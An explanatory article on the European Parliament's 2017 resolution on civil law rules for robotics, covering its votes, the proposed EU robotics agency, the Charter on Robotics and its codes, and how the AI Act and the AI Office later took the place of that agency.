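# The European agency for robotics and AI and the Charter on Robotics proposed by the European Parliament in 2017

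## What the Parliament adopted in February 2017

The European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* in Strasbourg on 16 February 2017. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose an EU law on robots. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, drafted it for the Committee on Legal Affairs. Its main subject is civil liability, or who pays when a robot injures someone or damages property. Its other proposals include a European agency for robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), a Charter on Robotics, a register of advanced robots and further work on technical standards.

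The resolution is a request and has no legal force of its own. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, amends laws and votes on them, but with few exceptions only the Commission, the EU's executive, may propose them. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a majority of all the Parliament's members can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission may refuse, but it must tell the Parliament why.

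### Drafting and votes

The work began in January 2015, when the Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on the legal questions that robotics and AI raise. Delvaux's draft report followed on 31 May 2016. Six other committees then gave opinions on it: Transport; Civil Liberties; Employment; Environment and Public Health; Industry and Research; and Internal Market and Consumer Protection. The first two were associated committees, a status the Parliament grants when a subject falls partly within another committee's field. Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, wrote the opinion for Industry. Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's procedural data, lists the member responsible for each opinion and 926 amendments under the procedure.

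The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions according to MacSurfer's *Robot kill switches & legal status*. The full Parliament debated it on 15 February and voted the next day.

Sources differ on the result of that final vote. In its press release of 16 February, the European Parliament (2017) reported 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Its online summary of the procedure, *Civil law rules on robotics*, lists 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, and Parltrack repeats those figures.

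The European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), the Polish edition of the official minutes, records the vote on the whole resolution as 396–123–85. The other count, 451 to 138, comes from a separate vote on the word "strictly" in one recital (a numbered clause in the preamble that gives reasons). The recital mentions that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be "strictly" liable for what a robot does, meaning liable without proof of fault. The liberal ALDE group asked for the separate vote, and members kept the word. That roll call came two before the final one, so the figure in the summary was probably copied from the wrong line.

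A request under Article 225 needs a majority of all members, which was 376 of the 751 seats at the time, so abstentions had the same effect as votes against. Delvaux's text passed with 20 votes to spare. On the same day, a report by the Belgian liberal Guy Verhofstadt on the EU's institutions passed under the simple-majority rule with 283 votes, which would not have been enough for the robotics resolution.

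The minutes also show which parts of the text members fought over.

| Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstentions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution as a whole | 396 | 123 | 85 | Passed |
| The word "strictly" in the recital on liability | 451 | 138 | 20 | Stayed in |
| Request to study whether the proposed agency should run the robot register | 412 | 202 | 14 | Stayed in |
| Amendment to delete the option of electronic personhood | 285 | 313 | 20 | Failed |
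| Recital on robots, lost jobs and a possible robot tax | 288 | 302 | 22 | Taken out |
| Call for a debate on new employment models and a basic income | 286 | 328 | 8 | Taken out |
| Recital on robotics and the concentration of wealth | 309 | 301 | 9 | Stayed in |

The closest votes concerned money and work. The committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), contained a recital on the danger that robots would take over much human work without enough new jobs to replace it. The recital suggested examining a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using them, to fund retraining and unemployment support. Members removed the whole recital. They also voted against discussing a universal income, although Delvaux had pleaded in the previous day's debate for a rational discussion backed by expert studies and asked colleagues not to kill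 it before it began (European Parliament, 2017).

Delvaux responded to the result by complaining on Twitter about a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate" (Agence Europe, *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*). Industry had argued that the fear of job losses was misplaced. The International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, maintained in Insurance Journal (2017) that automation creates jobs by raising productivity, and pointed out that industrial countries with many robots also have high employment, as in the German car industry. This correlation is weak evidence, since prosperous industries can afford both robots and workers. The adopted text is less one-sided than the quarrel suggests, as it still asks the Commission to monitor which jobs robots create and destroy, and to study how automation could affect the member states' social security systems.

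The ethical proposals had an easier passage. Each of the four principles at the head of the engineers' code won more than 500 votes.

### The requested directive on civil liability

In paragraph 65 of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament formally requested one law, a directive, which is a type of EU law that sets aims for member states to write into their national law. The directive was to deal with legal questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years.

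The resolution's preamble argues that robots able to learn would fall outside both ordinary liability rules and the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985. Ordinary rules work where a court can trace the harm to a particular person, such as the manufacturer or the user, who could have foreseen and avoided it. The Directive makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products without proof of fault, but the victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A robot that learns changes its behaviour through its own experience after it has left the factory, so it may cause harm that nobody foresaw, and the victim may find no defect.

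The Parliament left the Commission to choose between two liability models after evaluating them in depth. Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only that damage had occurred and that the robot's harmful functioning had caused it. Under the "risk management" approach, the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects would be liable, whether or not they had been negligent.

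Members did settle some points of the new law in advance. It was not to limit compensation merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm, except in cases of damage to property. Where several people were responsible, their shares were to depend on the instructions they had given the robot and on its autonomy, so a person who had trained a robot for a long time would bear more of the responsibility. Responsibility had to lie with a human "at least at the present stage".

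Paragraph 59 lists solutions for the Commission to study in its impact assessment. They include compulsory insurance modelled on car insurance, a compensation fund for uninsured damage, limited liability for those who pay into such a fund, and a registration number that would link each robot to its fund. The last is electronic personhood, a legal status that would make the most sophisticated autonomous robots themselves responsible for damage they cause. The Parliament asked the Commission to study creating this status "in the long run" but did not endorse it.

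The European Parliament was firmer on insurance in the annex, which sets out what the directive should contain, than in the main text. In the annex it wrote that an obligatory scheme "should be established", whereas in paragraph 59 it asked the Commission to explore such a scheme as one possibility.

No directive on civil law rules for robotics followed. Instead, the EU revised its general law on defective products. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software as a product and applies to goods that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025.

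### The institutional and ethical proposals

The Parliament worded its other proposals more cautiously than its request for a directive. In paragraphs 15 to 17 of the main text, it asked the Commission only to "consider" designating an agency. In the annex, the agency appears just as a body that could run the register "in case such an Agency is created". The Commission could therefore have drafted the entire directive without creating an agency. In paragraph 67, the Parliament noted that the proposal would have financial implications if the EU set up a new agency.

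According to the resolution's annex, the EU should introduce a system for registering advanced robots so that people can trace them. The main text limits this to categories of robots for which registration is relevant and necessary, using criteria that the Commission is to work out.

The Charter on Robotics is the last part of the annex. It contains a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees (panels that review research involving people) and two "licences", which are lists of duties and permissions for designers and users. No authority issues these licences, and the engineers' code is voluntary by its own terms. The Parliament asked the Commission to take the Charter's principles into account when proposing laws on robotics, but did not ask it to turn them into law.

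The Parliament requested the least on technical standards. It asked the Commission to "continue to work" with the European and international standards organisations on harmonising the standards internationally.

The Parliament showed this restraint partly because influential members did not want binding rules yet. Michał Boni, who wrote the Civil Liberties Committee's opinion, said in the plenary debate that this was "not the time for strong regulation" (European Parliament, 2017). He preferred soft law, meaning principles that the parties concerned agree to follow, together with existing laws adjusted to the new problems. Yet in the same speech he said he wanted it to be possible to register and monitor all artificial intelligence, which would have gone much further than Delvaux's register.

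Members also wanted advanced robots to carry a "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind the machine's decisions. They called for common criteria for choosing areas where developers may test robots in real conditions, and for committees on robot ethics in hospitals. Separate passages cover driverless vehicles, drones, care robots, surgical robots and implants. Parts of the resolution read more like a programme for a whole field of policy than an outline for one law, partly because seven committees worked on it.

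### What counts as a smart robot

Both the register and the directive needed a definition of the machines they would cover. The Parliament did not write a finished one. It asked the Commission to propose common EU definitions of "smart autonomous robots" and related systems, taking five characteristics into consideration:

- The robot acquires autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it trades and analyses those data.
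- It learns from experience and by interaction. This criterion is optional.
- It has "at least a minor physical support".
- It adapts its behaviour and actions to the environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

A driverless car would meet all of these criteria, and so would a care robot that finds its own way around a patient's home. A factory arm that repeats one fixed movement would not, because it does not adapt. Since learning is optional, a machine that responds to its surroundings by following programmed rules could still qualify.

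The third criterion has the largest consequences. It requires a physical body, so pure software, such as a chatbot or a program that scores loan applications, is not a smart robot. The Parliament did not explain how small a "minor" support may be, but the more plausible reading is that the computer running a program does not count. All software runs on some hardware, so the criterion would otherwise exclude nothing.

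The annex repeats the list with small differences. It omits the absence of life and the remark that learning is optional, and it uses the phrase "the form of the robot's physical support". Neither version fits the rest of the resolution very well. The scheme for classification and registration was built around machines that move or act in physical space, but members wrote throughout of "robotics and AI". One of their broadest principles, which applies even to AI without a body, is that it should always be possible to give the reasons for a decision taken with the help of AI that substantially affects someone's life.

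### The AI Act

The general EU law on artificial intelligence, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 or the AI Act, starts from software instead. It covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, whether or not they have a body. A robot comes under the Act if it contains such a system. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the Parliament approved it in March 2024, followed by the Council of member states' ministers in May. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few practices, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products and systems for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring, must meet requirements including risk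 management, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems are subject only to transparency duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining uses face few or no specific obligations. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which are large models that developers use to build many different applications.

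## The proposed agency and the bodies set up instead

The EU has no agency for robotics or AI. The AI Office, a department that the European Commission set up in 2024, supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models, while national authorities check most other uses of AI. The agency that the Parliament proposed in 2017 would have advised public authorities about robots. Like other EU agencies, it would have had its own legal personality, budget and staff, separate from the Commission.

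### What the agency was to do

In paragraph 16 of the resolution, the European Parliament described an agency that would supply "technical, ethical and regulatory expertise" to EU and national public bodies. The agency would help them respond in time to new developments, especially those that cross borders, and Parliament gave transport as an example. A driverless lorry that travels from Belgium to Germany comes under two road authorities, both of which may lack engineers who can judge how its software makes decisions.

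Under paragraph 17, the agency's staff would monitor uses of robots across sectors, identify standards for best practice and recommend regulation where appropriate. They would also define new principles and deal with possible consumer protection problems. Each year the Commission, and the agency if one existed, would report to the Parliament on developments in robotics and any action needed.

Members wanted the agency to have a "proper budget" and to employ regulators as well as outside technical and ethical experts. They did not say how large the budget should be, how many posts the agency should have, who would run it, or whether it should be independent of the Commission.

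The agency's proposed tasks did not include inspecting factories, approving robots for sale, fining companies or making any other decision that would bind a manufacturer. Members also wrote in the resolution that testing, certification and market approval should be necessary in only one member state, so they apparently expected national systems to keep that work. The only administrative job they had in mind for the agency was possibly running the robot register.

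The proposed robotics agency would have had much weaker powers than some EU agencies, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs. It would have been closer to the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), which collects and publishes information on dangers at work and has no inspectors.

### How the request weakened

Delvaux had asked for more in her draft of 31 May 2016, the European Parliament's *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), which treated the agency as something the EU should definitely have.

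| Point | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | "Calls for the creation" of one | "Asks the Commission to consider the designation" of one |
| The robot register | The agency "should" manage it | The agency "could" manage it if it exists |
| Yearly report to the Parliament | From the Commission and the agency | From the Commission, and from the agency "if created" |
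| Cost | The requested law "will not have any financial implications" | The law would have such implications "if a new European agency is set up" |

The first of these changes came in the Legal Affairs Committee. Delvaux's report of January 2017 contained the softer request, and the full Parliament kept it. The word "designation" may also have widened the Commission's options, since the Commission could have designated an existing EU agency instead of creating a new one. However, members did not explain the choice of word, and they may only have wanted to sound less demanding.

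In paragraph 9 of the draft, Delvaux asked for an agency with a proper budget and specialist staff, but in paragraph 37 she declared that the proposal would cost nothing. The final resolution removed this contradiction, though it still contained no cost estimate.

The committee did not update its explanatory statement to match the new text, so the statement attached to the January report still says that "the creation of a European Agency for robotics and AI is suggested". Later descriptions also used the stronger version. In August 2017, *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a text for the Parliament's research service, described the request as one for rules that would "establish" an agency.

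None of the six committees that gave opinions on the draft asked for an agency. Where they wanted help from a public body, they mostly turned to one that existed:

- The Civil Liberties Committee thought that the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a panel that advises the Commission, might eventually help to define ethical guidelines.
- The Employment Committee wanted the Commission and its agencies, in particular EU-OSHA, to study how robots and AI affect mental strain at work.
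- The Internal Market Committee wanted member states to have the power to recall products and punish infringements.
- The Industry Committee asked the Commission to write a code of ethics together with engineers, researchers and users.

The Transport and Environment committees made many requests to the Commission, but neither mentioned a new body for robotics. Even Delvaux seems to have given the agency little attention by the end. According to a summary of the European Parliament debate the day before the vote, her opening speech covered liability, standards, data protection, ethics and jobs. The summary records no remark about the agency by her or anyone else. It may be incomplete, but it would probably include a proposal that mattered greatly to members. Still, members were not hostile to the idea. In paragraph 2 of the adopted resolution, they asked the Commission to investigate whether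 an agency should run the register.

### Arguments for and against an agency

The Parliament's main argument was that robots would be sold and used across borders while the rules for them differed from country to country. In the explanatory statement to the 2016 draft, it warned that member states were already developing different laws and that these differences would hold the industry back. A common adviser could have given all the national authorities the same technical advice, which would have made similar decisions more likely. It could not have removed the differences, because it could not have overruled a national authority.

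Another argument for the agency is that few people understand both how a learning machine works and how to regulate it, and a small country may struggle to hire any of them. A single agency could employ such people for all the member states. This seems to be the best reason for an advisory body, and it applies regardless of how strict one thinks the rules should be.

Thomas Kirchberger, a legal researcher at the University of Linz, welcomed the proposal because so many fields needed attention. In *European Union Policy-Making on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, Kirchberger (2017) listed driverless vehicles, drones, care robots, medical robots and human enhancement as possible subjects for the agency, along with research, education, employment, the environment and intellectual property. He thought EU policymakers were ahead of developments for the moment and that a specialised agency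 would help them stay ahead.

One difficulty with the proposal is that the EU already had rules and specialised bodies for several of the fields on this list. For drones, the resolution refers to the regulation that established the aviation agency. Neither Kirchberger nor the Parliament discussed how a robotics agency would share the work with such bodies.

The day before the vote, the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body for the robotics industry, predicted in its *IFR statement on the proposed EU-wide rules on robotics* that an agency would "create bureaucratic overhead without delivering value". It argued that existing legislation covered the civil law questions, that global standards and EU directives dealt with product liability and safety, and that driverless cars were a matter for the EU's transport regulators.

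The point about transport is convincing, because judging a driverless car requires knowledge of road traffic as well as AI. The point about existing legislation is weaker, because the Parliament had suggested the agency mainly to provide expertise, and a product safety law does not give officials the knowledge to test a robot that keeps learning. The federation's members also had an interest in the outcome, as a monitoring body might have recommended new rules for their products.

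EUnited Robotics, a European industry association, also complained of "enormous bureaucracy", but it was referring to compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and the register. Its statement, reproduced in *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy* (Heney, 2017), does not mention the agency. EUnited did object that the Parliament was lumping together self-driving cars, medical devices, toys, industrial robots and software. If these products have little in common, a single agency for all of them makes less sense. But many of them now use similar machine learning methods, so specialists in those methods could be useful to several sectors.

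### The Commission's refusal

The Commission replied on 16 May 2017 in a document that Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310. According to lawyers at Covington & Burling, writing in the National Law Review, the Commission did not consider an agency necessary and instead proposed a high-level advisory body on robotics. The lawyers do not explain why it considered an agency unnecessary.

The rest of the reply suggests that the Commission generally preferred to work with existing EU laws and programmes. It was evaluating the Product Liability Directive and the Machinery Directive, which sets safety requirements for machines, including industrial robots. It planned to spend more on SPARC, a research partnership with the robotics industry that already had €700 million of EU money. It also wanted to examine whether common definitions of smart robots were needed. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research,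 had responded similarly in the European Parliament in February, when he answered the request for a liability law with a list of existing legislation that applied to robots.

At a much lower cost, an advisory body could supply some of the expertise Delvaux wanted, but it would advise only the Commission. The agency was also meant to support national authorities and report to the Parliament, and the Commission's offer contained no substitute for either function.

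### The expert group and the Parliament's later resolutions

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group resembled the body promised in 2017, but it covered AI in general rather than robotics. Before its work ended in 2020, it wrote ethics guidelines, a list of questions for developers to assess their own systems, and recommendations on policy and investment. The members were part-time advisers, so the group could not have monitored the market continuously, as the Parliament had wanted the agency to do.

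In February 2019 the Parliament adopted another resolution on AI and robotics, this time on industrial policy. In it the European Parliament (2019) recalled its 2017 resolution and said that existing rules should be reviewed and, if necessary, modified. Its focus had shifted towards competitiveness. According to Parltrack's summary, members recommended more investment, public-private partnerships and rapid development of 5G networks, and wanted public money to go to the sectors in which European industry could lead the world.

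The Parliament returned to the question of supervision on 20 October 2020, when it voted 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law on the ethics of AI, robotics and related technologies. The Spanish Socialist Ibán García del Blanco drafted the request, which was again based on Article 225 and included a complete draft regulation. Under the draft, each member state would appoint a supervisory authority, and the Commission or other EU bodies would coordinate these authorities.

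The national authorities would also issue a "European certificate of ethical compliance". Developers of high-risk technology would have to undergo an assessment by the authority and would receive the certificate if they passed. Developers of less risky technology could apply for one voluntarily. Public bodies would have far more to do than under the 2017 resolution, which had no comparable certificate and no authority to check whether anyone followed its ethical principles.

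To support the initiative, the Parliament's research service published an estimate that a common EU framework for the ethics of AI could add €294.9 billion to the EU's economic output and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. These figures cover the whole framework, so they do not show whether an agency would be worth its cost. They also depend on assumptions, which nobody could test in 2020, about how much common rules would increase people's trust in AI and their use of it.

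### The AI Office and the other bodies under the AI Act

In its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission suggested a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of national authorities and chaired by the Commission, instead of an agency. The proposal did not include an ethics certificate either. In the position it adopted in June 2023, the Parliament replaced the board with a "European Artificial Intelligence Office", an independent EU body with legal personality, its own secretariat and a seat in Brussels. The office closely resembled an agency, and the Parliament's demand for it was firmer than the one it had made in 2017.

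The final Act keeps the name of the Parliament's office but not its independence. The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy, and the Commission established it by its own decision in January 2024. Three other bodies work alongside it:

- The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state. It coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission.
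- The scientific panel consists of independent experts, who can warn the AI Office when they believe that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk at EU level. National authorities can ask the panel's experts for help.
- The advisory forum represents companies, civil society and researchers, and gives the Board and the Commission technical advice.

Together these bodies cover much of what the Parliament wanted from an agency in 2017, but the AI Office differs from the proposed agency in most respects.

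| | Agency proposed in 2017 | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | EU agency | Part of the Commission |
| Independence | Not specified | Works under the Commission's authority |
| Staff | Regulators and outside experts, number not given | Commission staff, with more than 140 planned in 2024 |
| Budget | "Proper", with no amount | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Expertise for public bodies | Main task | Supports national authorities, with help from the scientific panel |
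| Monitoring | Robots in all sectors | Mainly general-purpose AI models |
| Best practice | Identifies standards | Helps to draw up codes of practice for AI developers |
| New rules | Recommends them | Prepares guidelines and detailed rules for the Commission |
| Consumer protection | Deals with possible problems | Mostly left to national authorities |
| Yearly report to the Parliament | On all developments in robotics | None as broad; the Commission reviews the lists of banned and high-risk uses each year |
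| Power over companies | None | Can demand information, test models and require changes; the Commission can impose fines |
| Robots | Main subject | Only through the AI models they use |

The proposed agency and the bodies set up instead differ most in their powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Nobody proposed a similar power for the robotics agency, and giving one to a separate body would have been harder. In the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that institutions may not delegate wide discretion to outside bodies. The court has since relaxed this rule, but an agency's powers still need precise limits.

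The Commission may have political reasons to be lenient with a company it supervises, because it also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates trade with the countries where the largest developers are based. An independent agency would be better protected against such pressure, at least if it had a secure budget.

There is still no central body of experts on robots. If a company sells a household robot that runs on a large language model, the AI Office can examine the model's developer. A national market surveillance authority is responsible for the robot, and may have to apply machine safety law as well as the AI Act. Delvaux's agency was supposed to help in such cases.

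In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, and the Parliament and the Council reached agreement on it in May 2026. It does not change the AI Office's legal status. The Commission's version makes the Office the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It excludes products covered by EU safety laws, such as machinery, toys and medical devices. Most robots are such products, so the transfer of supervision to the Office largely does not affect them.

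The AI Act leaves room for an agency later. Under Article 112, the Commission must evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By August 2031, the Commission must report on how well enforcement works and, where appropriate, propose changes that address "the need for a Union agency".

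## The codes for robotics engineers and research ethics committees

The Charter on Robotics has no legal force, and its code for engineers is voluntary. The Commission was to take the Charter's principles into account when proposing laws, but it could consider them and then decide against them.

The codes are voluntary, although the European Parliament called for a "clear, strict and efficient" ethical framework in paragraph 11 of the resolution. A voluntary code can be clear and efficient, but it is hard to see how it could be strict.

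### Authorship and earlier work

According to the resolution, the Parliament's Scientific Foresight Unit helped draw up the Charter. The unit's panel had already commissioned a study for Delvaux's working group on robots and other computer systems that act on the physical world. The study, which van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos (2016) summarised in *How will robots change our lives?*, began with a survey of technical trends. Experts then wrote scenarios extending as far as 2050 and used the concerns these raised to identify laws that might need changing. Neither the summary nor the resolution names the people who wrote the Charter.

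The adopted text also mentions consultation with a European research project on robotics and neuroscience. The description fits the Human Brain Project, an EU-funded programme that included work on robots. The consultation probably had little influence on the two codes, because they are almost identical in wording to those in Delvaux's draft of May 2016, which does not mention the consultation.

The Charter belongs to the tradition of roboethics, which deals with the duties of people who design, make and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio founded roboethics in the early 2000s and edited a "roadmap" for the European Robotics Research Network (EURON) in 2006. *Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) describes the Charter as a reworking of Veruggio's approach. Like the Charter, the roadmap took principles from bioethics and human rights, but this resemblance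 does not prove that the Charter's drafters copied from the roadmap.

### The engineers' code

The code covers all research and development in robotics. It begins with four principles:

- **Beneficence:** robots should act in the best interests of humans.
- **Non-maleficence:** robots should not harm a human.
- **Autonomy:** people should be able to decide, with enough information and without coercion, on what terms they interact with robots.
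- **Justice:** society should share the benefits of robotics fairly, and care robots in particular should be affordable.

These are the standard principles of medical ethics, which the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous in a textbook. They fit engineering less well, because a doctor treats a particular patient, who can usually say what they want, while an engineer designs a machine for thousands of strangers with different interests. Engineers also have little control over whether a care robot is affordable, since manufacturers set the price and health insurers decide what to pay for.

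The drafters worded the first two principles as if robots could follow them, although the preamble makes humans the responsible agents. Elsewhere in the resolution, members also wrote that Asimov's laws, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, must be directed at designers, producers and operators because the laws cannot be converted into machine code.

That reason is weaker now that developers can give AI models instructions in ordinary language. Gao (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of 40,079 files that developers use to instruct AI coding agents. Gao did not test whether the agents follow these statements. Even if they do, a person still has to write the instructions and answer for them.

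After the four principles, the code has eight headings:

| Heading | What engineers and researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Respect people's dignity and autonomy, and work for the well-being of individuals and society |
| Precaution | Anticipate effects on safety and take proportionate precautions, while encouraging progress |
| Inclusiveness | Be transparent and let everyone concerned take part in decisions about the research |
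| Accountability | Answer for social, environmental and health effects on present and future generations |
| Safety | Protect people's well-being and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public |
| Reversibility | Program robots so that users can undo unwanted actions |
| Privacy | Keep private information secure, obtain consent and delete data on request |
| Maximising benefit and minimising harm | Assess the risks, and normally expose people to no more risk than in ordinary life |

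Most of these would suit any field of engineering, but reversibility is more specific to robotics. The programmer gives the robot a "reversibility model", which specifies which actions it can undo and how. A robot that has opened its lid, driven two metres forward and turned left can return to its earlier state by undoing these actions in reverse order: turning right, driving two metres back and closing the lid. This lets the user go back to the last point at which everything was in order.

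A robot cannot undo a whole sequence of actions if any one of them is irreversible. If it gives a parcel to the wrong person along the way, it can retrace its route but cannot get the parcel back. Whether an action is reversible also depends on circumstances, because a car may have parked behind the robot since it drove forward. A fixed list of reversible actions is therefore not enough.

The code calls reversibility a necessary condition of controllability. This is true in control engineering, where a system is controllable if suitable commands can take it from any state to any other, including back again, but not in the everyday sense of control. A driver controls a car by braking in time, although nobody can undo a crash. The most useful part of the reversibility model for safety is probably the list of actions that the robot cannot undo, since it could ask a human before taking them,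 though the code does not require it to.

### A delivery robot in the street

Under the privacy heading of the code for robotics engineers, engineers should obtain informed consent before "any man-machine interaction". If a company tests a small robot that carries groceries along the pavement, the customer can consent when ordering, but passers-by cannot consent beforehand. The robot's cameras record them before anybody can ask, and a pedestrian who steps aside has already interacted with the machine. If the robot itself asked for consent, that would also be an interaction.

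A narrower reading would limit the duty to people who take part in the research, as in a medical trial. This would be workable, but the word "any" counts against it. EU data protection law is less demanding, because consent is one of several legal grounds for processing personal data. A company can instead rely on a legitimate interest, unless people's rights outweigh it.

The rule on risk is also difficult to apply. The code first allows risks no greater than those of ordinary life, so a slow robot that is less dangerous than a bicycle would pass. But its explanation of the rule adds that people should not face "additional" risks either. Almost any new machine on a pavement adds some risk, so a strict reading would forbid testing one there.

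A larger gap is that the Charter's introduction says ethical decisions should follow a "pre-set hierarchy of values", but the Charter never states the hierarchy. If an old man collapses unconscious in front of a robot, sending video to the ambulance service would be in his best interests. However, the privacy rule allows engineers to let the robot identify people only in exceptional circumstances and with their clear consent, which he cannot give. Most people would put his life before his privacy, but the Charter does not rank the two.

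The drafters could have been more specific. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans (2016) proposed that people should always be able to make a robot obey them, with two precautions. The robot should first give a warning the user can understand if an order might endanger the user or anyone else, and it should be able to refuse an order that might endanger other people.

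This puts other people's safety first, the user's freedom second and the user's own safety third. A robot that followed this ranking would refuse a user's order to race through a crowd outside a school. The ranking does not settle what the robot should do about the collapsed man, but engineers could at least program and test it.

### The code for research ethics committees

The Charter's second code is for research ethics committees, which hospitals and universities have long used to review studies on people. Under the code, reviewers should be independent of the researchers and of the organisation's management, have suitable expertise and be open to scrutiny. Each committee should include both men and women, people with broad experience of robotics research, at least one ethics specialist and members who bring lay views. If the research concerns health, education or social services, some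 members should use those services.

The committee should protect the participants, consider the researchers' own safety and judge the proposal's scientific merit. Scientific merit matters ethically because a badly designed experiment exposes people to risk without teaching anyone much. Research organisations should then monitor approved projects until they end, with closer checks on riskier ones. If a monitoring report raises serious concerns, the committee should ask for a full account and review the project again.

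The final step became vaguer during drafting. In the European Parliament's draft of May 2016, a committee that judged a study unethical was to consider withdrawing its approval and "require" the researchers to suspend or end the work. In the adopted version, the withdrawal "should be considered" and the research "should be suspended or discontinued", but it is no longer clear who should do this. The change, which may be only careless editing, removed the only order that a committee could give.

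Apart from the need for expertise in robotics, hardly anything in this code concerns robots. It would work equally well for psychology experiments.

### Ethics review of real-world tests

Under the designers' licence, designers should also obtain a research ethics committee's positive opinion before testing a robot "in a real environment" or involving people in its development. Taken literally, this covers testing a harvesting robot in an empty field, although the committees' own code deals with research on human participants. The requirement would also be awkward for companies without an ethics committee, since the Charter contains no rule on where they should apply.

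Under the AI Act, a public authority takes the place of the ethics committee. Article 60 sets requirements for testing certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions before they go on sale.

| | Charter on Robotics | AI Act, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Binding |
| Approval | Research ethics committee | National market surveillance authority |
| No answer from the reviewer | No rule | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless national law excludes this |
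| Length of the test | No limit | Up to six months, with a possible extension of six more |
| Consent | From people before any interaction | From people who take part, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Personal data | Designers delete them on request | Participants can withdraw and have them deleted |
| Undoing | Users can undo the robot's actions | People can reverse or disregard the system's decisions |

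The Act's consent rule is easier to follow than the Charter's because it concerns participants rather than everyone who encounters the system. The approval rule is a weaker safeguard in one respect, because an overworked authority may let a test go ahead by not answering. Article 60 preserves any ethics review that other laws require but does not itself require one.

As adopted in 2024, these rules apply to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. They do not apply to AI in products such as machinery, so the grocery robot would mainly come under product safety law and national traffic rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending Article 60 to AI in such products.

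### Nevejans's criticism

Nevejans supported the idea of a charter. She thought the EU should at least develop something of this kind if it had no binding text on the ethics of robots. But she objected that the Parliament had mixed different sorts of text in one non-binding document, which made it unclear who had to follow what.

A profession normally writes its own code of conduct, and the usual punishment for breaking it is exclusion from the professional body. The Parliament's code did not come from the robotics industry, so there was no such body to enforce it. A licence is normally a contract, such as one between a software company and its customer. Nevejans pointed out that parts of the Charter could become binding if people wrote them into contracts, while the rest would remain moral advice. Courts and companies might then struggle to interpret the document as a whole.

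The Charter's introduction partly addresses this concern by stating that the code should complement the law and "not replace the need to tackle all major legal challenges". This sentence was already in the draft of May 2016, five months before Nevejans finished her study, so it was not a reply to her. It also does not resolve the problem, because she was worried about confusion between the texts and did not expect the Charter to displace legislation. Members could have stated the legal status of each part, but did so only for the engineers' code.

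*Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, published on Robohub in 2017 by a contributor to the British *Principles of Robotics* of 2010, called the engineers' code the most important of the resolution's recommendations and expressed regret that the press had concentrated on electronic personhood. Aída Ponce Del Castillo of the European Trade Union Institute, however, argued that the Charter could not serve as a tool of governance because it was voluntary.

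### Evidence on codes of ethics

This disagreement depends partly on whether engineers make different decisions when they have a code. The most relevant experiments come from software development. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer.

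The researchers randomly assigned 78 participants to read a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text. They told the other 90 only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then considered 11 dilemmas, such as whether to collect user data or take code home, and either chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. The ACM code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma.

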